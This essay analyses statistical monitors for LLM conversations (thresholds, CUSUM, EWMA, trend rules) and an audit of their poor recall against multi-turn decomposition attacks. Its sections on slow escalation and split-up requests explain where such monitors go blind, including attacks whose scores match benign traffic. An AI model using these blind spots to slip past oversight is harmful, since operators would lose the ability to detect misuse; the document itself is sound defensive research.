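In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a calibrated threshold on raw scores can perform about as well as methods that accumulate evidence. Their rule raises an alarm the first time a scorer's probability of safety falls below a threshold. This is equivalent to applying the maximum rule to harm scores. They set the threshold with conformal risk control (CRC) in one version and an upper confidence bound (UCB) in the other.

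They compared these with two versions of E-valuator, which estimates a likelihood ratio from all the scores so far. E-valuator-anytime uses the threshold from Ville's inequality, and E-valuator-PAC uses the calibrated threshold described above. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data, on three kinds of material:

- Mathematics: step-by-step solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step, and a wrong final answer counted as unsafe.
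- FineHarm: single replies to single prompts. The scorer was a small model trained on this dataset to detect harm token by token.
- Anthropic red teaming: multi-turn conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at every turn.

| Data | False-alarm target | Power | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Met, except by E-valuator-anytime on Mistral-7B at 5% and 10% | E-valuator-anytime highest at low targets; CRC above UCB; UCB similar to E-valuator-PAC | CRC and UCB |
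| FineHarm | Met by all four | CRC and UCB highest, close to 100% | CRC and UCB |
| Red teaming | Met by all four | E-valuator-PAC highest; below 80% with Llama Guard | CRC and UCB |

On the mathematics problems, the simple rules flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, and both versions of E-valuator flagged them much later. E-valuator-anytime's high power at low false-alarm targets is partly due to its excess false alarms. Power also depended heavily on the quality of the scores. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step scorer with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, power at a false-alarm target of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

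Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the cases each monitor detected, so a monitor can have a longer average delay simply because it catches more attacks. Suppose one monitor catches 60 of 100 attacks, each 40% of the way through. A second catches the same 60 at the same points, plus 20 harder ones 90% of the way through. The second monitor's average delay is 52.5%, compared with 40% for the first, although it is never later on any attack. If a missed attack counts as a delay of 100%, the averages become 62% for the second monitor and 64% for the first. E-valuator-PAC caught more attacks than the simple rules on the red-teaming data, so some of its longer delay there may come from the additional attacks. Comparing delays only on attacks that every monitor caught would remove this effect.

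The delay is also a fraction of the whole sequence rather than a count from the onset, so an attack that begins in the last quarter of a conversation has a delay of at least 75% even if the monitor responds immediately.

The red-teaming data have success labels, so the conversations labeled safe are mostly failed attacks, and the false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary users.

In Sadhuka and colleagues' own experiments, the simple rule, with a PAC threshold on the verifier's latest score, did worse than E-valuator. It had equal or lower power on all six datasets and usually stopped failing runs later. On HotpotQA at a 40% target, it stopped them after 4.3 steps on average, compared with 3.2 for E-valuator. Differences between the scorers may explain the disagreement. Combining scores adds little when a scorer is good enough for one bad score to be decisive, and the simple rules had the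 highest power on FineHarm, which had the strongest scorer. Combining scores can help more when the scorer is weak, which fits E-valuator-PAC's advantage with Llama Guard.

The same calibration methods can limit the miss rate instead. The operator calibrates on harmful conversations and chooses the highest threshold that misses no more than the permitted share of them. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems and met their targets, but there were many false alarms when the permitted miss rate was low. The guarantee is less reliable for attacks, because attackers can change their methods after calibration.

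### When users differ from the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration conversations resemble those in deployment. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate on new benign traffic and warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from what real users write.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents whose calibrated threshold failed badly on new inputs. The threshold initially flagged none of 192 benign replies from either of two models. If those replies were independent, this would support a false-positive rate of at most 1.6% at 95% confidence. After the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of benign replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. It had also become so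 strict that it caught only 1 of the first model's 19 real failures, down from 11.

Gao found a similar gap in a test of whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. A threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. The probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. In the same test, a monitor with a 5% target flagged 2.7% of benign cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack.

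Calibrating on logged live conversations reduces the mismatch, but some of them may be undetected attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 contains about three attacks. With a target of 0.1%, the PAC threshold would be the highest maximum in the sample, which probably belongs to one of those attacks. The threshold would then be too high to catch most other attacks. Reviewing the conversations with the highest maxima prevents this, provided that the reviewer removes only real attacks.

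### Longer conversations

Length is one difference that an operator can anticipate. Suppose the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on five-turn conversations, and users then hold conversations of 50 turns. With independent turns, normally distributed log-odds and attacks one standard deviation above benign use, the effect depends on the statistic:

| Statistic | False-alarm rate at 50 turns |
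|---|---|
| Running mean | about 1% |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios, no lower boundary | about 2% |
| Maximum | about 10% |
| CUSUM | about 10% or more |
| Plain sum of raw scores | close to 100% |

The running mean varies most in the opening turns, so later turns add almost no false alarms. The sum of log-likelihood ratios drifts downward in benign conversations and rarely rises back. CUSUM does at least as badly as the maximum because its statistic is zero or higher at the start of each block of five turns.

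Some datasets have an extreme mismatch in conversation length. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, note that in CoSafe, a set of red-teaming conversations, every positive example has three user turns and every negative example has one. A threshold calibrated on those negatives doesn't account for accumulation across turns, because the highest value in a one-turn conversation is its only value. Mishra and colleagues built their own benchmark with eight user turns in every conversation.

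A calibration set with a realistic mix of lengths gives the right overall false-alarm rate, but the rate is still higher for longer conversations. Suppose 90% of benign conversations have four turns, 10% have 50, and the maximum rule has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. The rate is then about 0.5% for the short conversations and about 5.7% for the long ones.

A live monitor can't set its threshold by a conversation's final length, because a user at turn 5 might leave at turn 6 or turn 60. Length-specific thresholds are only possible when the application fixes the number of turns or the monitor reviews finished conversations. A live threshold can still depend on the current turn number.

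Calibration on the maximum covers this case with one change. If the threshold at turn *t* is a positive number *h_t*, comparing *S_t* with *h_t* is the same as comparing *S_t*/*h_t* with 1. The operator can choose the shape of the threshold curve on one set of benign conversations, then scale it using the highest value of this ratio in another set. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a related method for robots, with 30% of the calibration runs used to set the shape of the limit and 70% to set its distance from normal behavior. It extends shorter runs to a common length by repeating their last score. This would be risky in chat data, because repeating the last score of a four-turn conversation 46 times adds no information about turn 50.

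The threshold can also vary by turn so that the chance of a first false alarm is the same at every turn. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends this for CUSUM and sets the thresholds by simulation. The simulation generates many benign CUSUM values for the first turn, sets the threshold at a high quantile and discards the values above it. For each later turn, it draws starting values from those that remain, adds an increment, and sets the threshold in the same way. Because CUSUM starts at zero, the early thresholds are low, which speeds up detection of attacks that begin immediately. A false-alarm rate of 1% over 50 turns requires a chance of only 0.02% per turn, so the simulation needs tens of thousands of streams. It also needs a realistic model of how benign turns depend on each other.

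### From average run length to conversations

Control-chart software usually asks for an average run length instead of a conversation false-alarm rate. If a false alarm is equally likely on every turn, the earlier formula for independent errors gives the chance of one within *T* turns:

1 − (1 − 1/ARL)^T

where ARL is the average run length. This is close to *T*/ARL when the chance is small. A 1% rate requires an average run length of about 500 turns for five-turn conversations, 2,000 for 20 turns and 5,000 for 50 turns.

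This formula is exact for the maximum rule with independent scores. For CUSUM it is an approximation, which Pollak and Tartakovsky justify for long average run lengths in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* simulated CUSUM and three related rules ten million times each and found that the formula's assumption held closely at an average run length of about 200. The formula overestimates CUSUM's false alarms in the first few turns, before the statistic has had time to rise from zero.

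The average run length is misleading when the threshold comes from a small sample. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) proves that run lengths then no longer follow the formula, because every turn shares the same error in the threshold. In an extreme case, an operator sets the threshold for the maximum rule at the highest score from 1,000 benign turns. Half of all runs then end within 1,000 turns, but the average run length is infinite, because a few calibration sets contain a score so extreme that later turns almost never exceed it.

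A monitor calibrated on a large sample can still miss its target average run length. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) used 400 streams to calibrate a risk monitor to an average run length of 200,000, but measured 153,625 on new streams. Counting the conversations with a false alarm is more direct and requires no assumption about run lengths.

### Base rates and the response to an alarm

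Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service matches the 90.8% power and 1.20% false-positive rate of Corll's formula and handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. It raises 908 correct alarms and 0.0120 × 999,000 = 11,988 false ones, so its precision is 908/12,896, or 7%.

If a fraction π of conversations is harmful, precision is

π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

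| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision at 1.20% false alarms | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 48% |

These figures are optimistic because they hold power at 90.8%, whereas a stricter threshold catches fewer attacks. Lower false-alarm rates are also harder to verify. Setting a PAC threshold for a rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 benign conversations.

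Whether 7% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service refuses to continue, it interrupts 13 benign conversations for every attack it stops, and many operators would want a much stricter threshold. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a slower and better classifier, the same threshold adds work on 1.3% of traffic, which may be acceptable.

Suppose this second classifier confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 817 correct alarms and 599 false ones, a precision of 58%, while overall power falls to 82%. The 5% rate must be measured on benign conversations that have already set off the first alarm, since these are the ones most likely to look harmful.

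*Escalate or Close* (2026) calculates when the second stage of a system that screens web requests costs more in total than the first. If the first stage forwards 1% of benign traffic, this happens once a second-stage check costs more than 100 times as much as a first-stage check. The ratio is 20 if the first stage forwards 5%, and 1,000 if it forwards 0.1%.

The second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't forward. When the fast model in the same study examined all the traffic, it escalated 99% of attacks of one type missing from its training data. The combined system escalated only 19% of those attacks when a simpler text model screened the requests first and forwarded the 20% it ranked highest. A first stage therefore needs a lenient threshold, and its miss rate deserves as much testing as its false-alarm rate.

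Human review time limits how many alarms an operator can handle. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing the original 12,896 alarms would take about 1,075 hours, while reviewing the 1,416 left after the second classifier would take 118. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can calculate the false-alarm rate to allow from the hours they have available.

The response to an alarm also determines what to calibrate on. If an alarm suspends a user's account, the relevant false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users who ever trigger one. A user who holds 100 benign conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one. The operator should then calibrate on the highest value of the statistic over each user's whole history, and the sample size becomes the number of users.

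## Detecting slow escalation

A strict threshold reduces power the most when an attack barely raises the scores. In such an attack, the scores may rise slightly and stay there, climb a little with every turn, or exactly match those of benign conversation because the harm lies only in how the turns fit together. Mishra and colleagues describe this last kind of harm as "compositional", built from turns that are individually acceptable. A better running statistic can help detect a small rise or a gradual climb, but not an attack whose scores match benign ones.

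### The most that any rule can detect

Take the same model as for Wald's test, with independent, normally distributed log-odds that average *d* standard deviations higher on attack turns. A turn that lies *x* standard deviations above the benign average has the log-likelihood ratio d·x − d²/2, so over *T* turns the total is

d × (x_1 + … + x_T) − T·d²/2

This total depends on the scores only through their sum, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best possible test compares the sum with a threshold. On benign turns the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √T, and a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33·√T. On attack turns the mean is d·T and the standard deviation is the same. The power of the best test is therefore

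Φ(d·√T − 2.33)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The limit also covers rules that check after every turn. Whether such a rule has raised an alarm by turn *T* depends only on the same *T* scores, so it is one of the tests the lemma compares.

| Attack turns | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| 10 | 6% | 23% | 80% |
| 20 | 11% | 46% | 98% |
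| 50 | 29% | 89% | over 99% |

Reaching 90% power takes about 13/d² turns, which is 13 turns for *d* = 1, 52 for *d* = 0.5 and 208 for *d* = 0.25. Few conversations last that long, so in practice catching faint attacks requires increasing *d* with a better scorer.

Dependence between turns lowers the limit further, because an attacker's scores are then hard to distinguish from those of a user who always scores a little high. If every pair of turns in a conversation has a correlation of 0.3, the limit for 20 attack turns with *d* = 1 drops from 98% to 27%, and no number of turns can raise it above 31%.

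A benign opening helps because it shows how high the user's scores normally are. If the attack starts at turn 11 of the same 20-turn conversation, the limit for a rule that knows the onset is 69%, even though there are half as many attack turns. Comparing users with their own earlier turns can detect attacks that a comparison with the average user would miss, but only if the attack doesn't begin immediately.

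### Tuning for a small lasting rise

CUSUM's midpoint reference is set above the benign average by half the expected rise, as in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024). *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) points out that Moustakides' optimality proof applies when the true rise is exactly twice the distance from the benign average to the reference.

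An operator has to guess the rise, so the next table shows how a wrong guess affects the average number of attack turns before an alarm. The figures use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, and each threshold is set for an average run length of 500 benign turns.

| CUSUM tuned for a rise of | Reference | Threshold | True rise 0.25 | True rise 0.5 | True rise 1 | True rise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
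| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.3 | 71 | 26 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 98 | 31 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 150 | 55 | 12 | 3.0 |

If the guessed rise is wrong by a factor of two, detection takes at most about a third more turns when the true rise is 0.5 or more. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) reports similar tolerance in a worked example, with almost identical results for reference values from 0.15 to 0.28. Larger errors delay detection more when the guess is too high than when it is too low. A CUSUM tuned for a rise of 2 takes more than twice as long as necessary to detect a rise of 0.5, because the reference value exceeds the average score during the attack and the statistic drifts downward. An operator who is unsure should tune for the smallest rise worth detecting.

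Errors in the benign level do more damage. For the CUSUM tuned for a rise of 1, setting the benign average a quarter of a standard deviation too low cuts the average run length from 500 turns to about 100. Setting it too high by the same amount increases the time to detect a rise of 1 from 9 turns to 15. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested a CUSUM on yes-or-no observations with both levels set 0.1 too high, for example 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.6. In every case tested, the CUSUM did substantially worse than a change-point model, which does not require the levels in advance.

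Scores are rarely normal, so half the rise is only a starting point. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) describes a way to refine it:

1. Choose several reference values around half the rise.
2. For each one, set the threshold that gives the same average run length.
3. Resample benign data and add the expected rise to it.
4. Keep the reference that raises the alarm soonest.

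The operator can run the same procedure on logged benign chats, using the conversation false-alarm rate in place of the average run length. Resampling whole conversations instead of single turns preserves the dependence between turns.

Short conversations may also call for a lower reference. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) studied production runs of 30 inspections in which the monitored ratio rises from 1 to 1.05. The long-run rule sets the reference at 1.025, but 1.014 gave the shortest average delay. The best value depended on run length, so there is no reason to expect the long-run value to be best for a ten-turn chat.

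### The averaging weight

The weight *w* of an EWMA has to depend on the expected rise too. Suppose the threshold lies *L* steady-state standard deviations above the benign average. For small *w* that is a height of about L·√(w/2). Writing *u* for this height as a fraction of the rise *d*, the earlier formula for the delay becomes

delay ≈ (L²/2d²) × [−ln(1 − u)/u²]

which is smallest at *u* ≈ 0.72. Solving for the weight gives

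w ≈ (d/L)²

With *L* = 3, the best weight is about 0.11 for a rise of 1, with a delay of about 11 turns, and about 0.03 for a rise of 0.5, with a delay of about 44 turns. Halving the rise cuts the best weight to a quarter and quadruples the delay. False alarms still vary somewhat with the weight when *L* is fixed, so these weights are starting values for calibration.

Overestimating the rise is again worse than underestimating it. An EWMA with *w* = 0.03 detects a rise of 1 after about 15 turns instead of 11. With *w* = 0.11, the threshold is 0.72, but an attack with a rise of 0.5 moves the average only toward 0.5, so the alarm is triggered only if noise pushes the average over the threshold.

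*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* found that for any chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM, there is a plain CUSUM with nearly the same delay for immediate changes and a shorter delay for later ones. The weakness of the combined chart is inertia. If the EWMA happens to be low when the attack begins, it first has to climb back.

### Ramps and trend statistics

On a ramp there is no single rise to tune for. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) deals with this by estimating the rise from the scores themselves. For a lasting rise of unknown size, it works as follows:

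1. Take a possible onset, and let *m* be the number of turns since then and *S* the sum of their standardized scores.
2. The log-likelihood ratio for a rise of *d* is d·S − m·d²/2. It is largest when *d* = S/m, the average of those scores.
3. Substituting that value gives S²/(2m).
4. Repeat for every possible onset with a positive sum and keep the largest result.

CUSUM makes the same search over onsets but with *d* fixed in advance. A GLR for ramps assumes instead that the scores rise by *g* on the first attack turn, 2g on the second and so on. The best-fitting slope then gives

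(x_1 + 2x_2 + … + m·x_m)² / [2 × (1² + 2² + … + m²)]

Suppose benign scores average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At turn 7 of stream D, the flat version of the GLR reaches 6.1 and places the onset at turn 4. The ramp version reaches 6.9 and places it at turn 3, the first turn above the benign average. With any threshold between 3.8 and 6.1, both versions raise an alarm at turn 7, as does the CUSUM tuned for a rise of 1 in the table above. The GLR is mainly useful when the rise a CUSUM assumes might be badly wrong. It also needs a higher threshold than a CUSUM that assumes the right rise, because searching over more patterns produces more chance matches in noise.

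Trend statistics test only whether scores are rising. The simplest is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores. It ignores their overall level, which avoids flagging users just because their scores are always high but discards evidence when the level is informative. The following comparison uses ten-turn attacks whose scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations per turn, from 0.2 to 2.0. It applies each rule once, after turn 10, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

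| Rule | Power, independent turns | Power, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 94% | 69% |
| Sum or mean | 88% | 30% |
| Slope | 31% | 44% |

When turns are independent, a plain sum loses little power by ignoring the shape of the ramp, and the slope has less power than even the maximum, which has 36%. When turns are correlated, the slope beats the sum because subtracting the overall level also removes the differences between users. The best possible rule uses both the level and the trend. Whether the sum or the slope is better depends on how much benign users differ, which an operator can measure from logged conversations.

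### Three rising scores

A cruder trend rule, used for the escalation bonus in Corll's formula, triggers when three consecutive scores are in increasing order. If benign scores are independent and never tie, all six orderings of three scores are equally likely, so any three consecutive turns have a 1/6 chance of triggering the rule. At least one such run would then appear in 42% of five-turn benign conversations, 77% of ten-turn ones and 97% of twenty-turn ones.

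The rule barely responds to a real ramp. When scores climb by 0.2 standard deviations per turn, the chance that three given scores rise in order goes from 17% to about 23%, so seeing them rise gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Three given scores become more likely than not to rise in order only when the ramp climbs by about 0.9 standard deviations per turn, which is too fast to count as slow escalation.

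This problem affects Corll's formula less because most of its pattern scores are exactly 0, so strict increases are rare, and because the bonus alone can't cause a block. A classifier with continuous scores lacks this protection. The rule fails because it uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the increases, so 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 counts as much as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7.

### When the scores match

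Setting *d* = 0 in the power limit gives Φ(−2.33), or 1%. Power equals the false-alarm rate, so the monitor does no better than flagging one conversation in a hundred at random. The same result holds even if the scores aren't normally distributed or independent. If attack and benign conversations produce the same distribution of score sequences, every rule, including one that accumulates scores across turns, raises alarms on both at the same rate.

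Even if individual attack turns have the same distribution of scores as benign turns, their scores could cluster differently or come in a different order, and a statistic that measures clustering or order could then detect the attack. If the distributions of whole score sequences also match, detection requires a different score, such as one from a scorer that takes the earlier turns into account.

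### An audit of CUSUM on split-up requests

Pratap and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that this is what happens in practice. Their audit covered 6,000 four-turn decomposition attacks, 1,000 for each model, which split a harmful request into innocuous parts. The monitor, a CUSUM over per-turn log-likelihood ratios, raised an alarm on 12.11% of the 2,526 successful attacks and 15.1% of the failed ones.

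Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down a prediction that if attack turns had almost no drift, alarms would be rare or late, and no more frequent on attacks than expected by chance. The results matched, and they concluded that drift was absent. In their account, every message in a decomposition attack is polite and its score stays in the benign range, so the statistic stays near zero. The theorems about CUSUM are correct but don't apply here, because they require a positive drift during attacks.

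This diagnosis is an inference from alarm rates. Pratap and colleagues do not report the average increment on either attack or benign turns, which would measure the drift directly.

Comparing 12.1% with 15.1% can't replace that measurement, because neither rate describes benign users. If every attack raised the scores by the same amount, whether or not it succeeded, the two rates would be about equal even if the drift were strong.

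The rates for individual models give a better idea of what happened:

| Model | Jailbroken | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Across all six models, the alarm rate has no clear relationship with a model's vulnerability (the correlation is about +0.1). Pratap and colleagues describe the two as anti-correlated, citing Gemma and DeepSeek.

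The counts in the table also suggest that the mix of models does not fully explain the low recall. If alarms had been unrelated to success within each model, the monitor would have flagged about 362 of the successful attacks. It flagged 306, well below what chance would explain if the conversations were independent. A plausible reason is that the same suspicious wording raises the score and makes the model refuse. The successful attacks would then be the ones that looked most innocent, and recall measured only on them would understate how well the monitor detects attempts.

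### How much four turns can show

When an attack has only four turns, low recall is weak evidence that drift is absent. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no rule could detect more than 9% of such attacks with *d* = 0.5 or 37% with *d* = 1, even though drift is positive in both cases.

The power limit also gives the minimum drift needed to reach a given detection rate. The monitor flagged 13.8% of all 6,000 attacks. Under the limit's assumptions, reaching that rate over four turns with 1% false alarms requires attack turns to score at least 0.6 standard deviations above benign ones. That minimum falls to about 0.3 with 5% false alarms and to zero with 13.8%. Pratap and colleagues tuned the threshold to a fixed false-alarm budget but do not give its value, so the result is compatible with either no drift or moderate drift.

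Their figures also combine results from two scorers, a keyword scorer used on half of the conversations and a language model used on the other half. A keyword scorer can completely miss an attack written in ordinary language, as Corll's patterns did on SafeMTData. If the keyword scorer caught nothing and the successful attacks were split evenly between the two scorers, the language model's recall would have been about 24%. Pratap and colleagues say the most important follow-up to this part of the audit is separate results for the two scorers.

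It is also unclear whether the scorer read the whole conversation or single messages. The paper says the monitor examined the cumulative conversation after each turn, but it attributes the failure to harm that exists only in the cumulative framing, which a scorer reading the whole conversation would have had. If the scorer had that framing and still gave low scores, the fault was in the scorer rather than the statistic. If it read single messages, the audit tested a weaker monitor than intended.

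Drift depends on the scorer as well as the attack. Yan and colleagues also used CUSUM on multi-turn attacks, with a scorer that reads the conversation so far, and caught about nine in ten. This shows that multi-turn attacks can produce drift, but it doesn't refute the audit's result, because the audit used different attacks and benign conversations.

### The original sequential monitor

Pratap and colleagues set out to test the monitor from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2025). That paper left open how evidence should accumulate, so Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM because it has the strongest theory.

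*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the original monitor. After each new input, a language model reads all user messages and tool outputs so far, but not the assistant's replies, and estimates the probability that the requests serve a malicious purpose. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. All accumulation of evidence across turns takes place inside the language model. Chen and colleagues tried several prompts, some with a list of harm categories, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

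Their benchmark, DecomposedHarm, splits harmful tasks for AI agents into human-checked steps that look harmless. It marks the step at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and an alarm at or before that step counts as a detection. Pratap and colleagues quote a 93% defense success rate for the original monitor on this benchmark, compared with the 12.11% recall in their own test.

Pramod and colleagues tested the approach independently on 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from DecomposedHarm, along with versions of the harmful tasks that had benign requests mixed in. A language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools. With Gemma 4 also serving as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on benign tasks, the results were:

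| Monitor | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, all inputs so far | 0.945 | 94% |
| Pramod and colleagues' prompt, whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 96% |
| Latest agent message only | 0.904 | 78% |

The original result is therefore credible for these tasks, although the test reuses the same requests and can't show that the monitor works on other attacks.

### Explaining the gap

Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual steps in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than the messages in their own attacks. The last row of the table supports this, since a monitor that saw one message at a time still caught 78% of the attacks. However, that monitor scored the agent's actions rather than the user's requests, and an agent sending a phishing email is stronger evidence of an attack than a user asking for a draft.

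Differences in conversation length and alarm threshold could explain much of the rest. The attacks in DecomposedHarm have between three and thirteen steps, with a median of seven. With *d* = 1, power is at most 37% for four turns at a 1% false-alarm rate and 91% for seven turns at a 10% rate. The same scorer could therefore miss most attacks in one study and catch most in the other, even if each turn were equally suspicious in both.

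The choice of labels matters as well. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful. Their whole-conversation monitor flagged 82% to 99% of these copies on nine of the ten language models they ran it with, and it gave high scores to the refusals themselves. Under the audit's labels, these flags would all be false positives. A monitor that detected attempts reliably would therefore have had a false-positive rate far above 15.1% in the audit. The audit's monitor also flagged few failed attacks, so it was insensitive, whatever the cause.

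The 93% is also a weak measure of timing, because an alarm on the first message of an attack counts in full. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues defined a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of its goal. With a threshold fixed on separate benign conversations, the original prompt raised its first alarm inside that window in 3% of attacks and before it in 91%. Starting the window one message earlier increased the 3% to 16%, because some alarms came on the user request that led to the harmful step.

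An early alarm isn't necessarily a mistake. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms from other monitors and found that 18 came during preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target. Two came on steps that were already harmful, and only one was baseless. When escalation is slow, the point where harm begins is open to dispute. Two language models independently marked the first harmful commitment in 40 conversations and chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

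The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap comes from quieter attacks, shorter conversations, a stricter threshold, the keyword scorer or the use of CUSUM. The records released by Pratap and colleagues identify the scorer for each conversation, so anyone can separate the two halves. Testing the drift would also require scoring benign four-turn conversations with the same monitor and reporting the average increment for both the attack and benign conversations.
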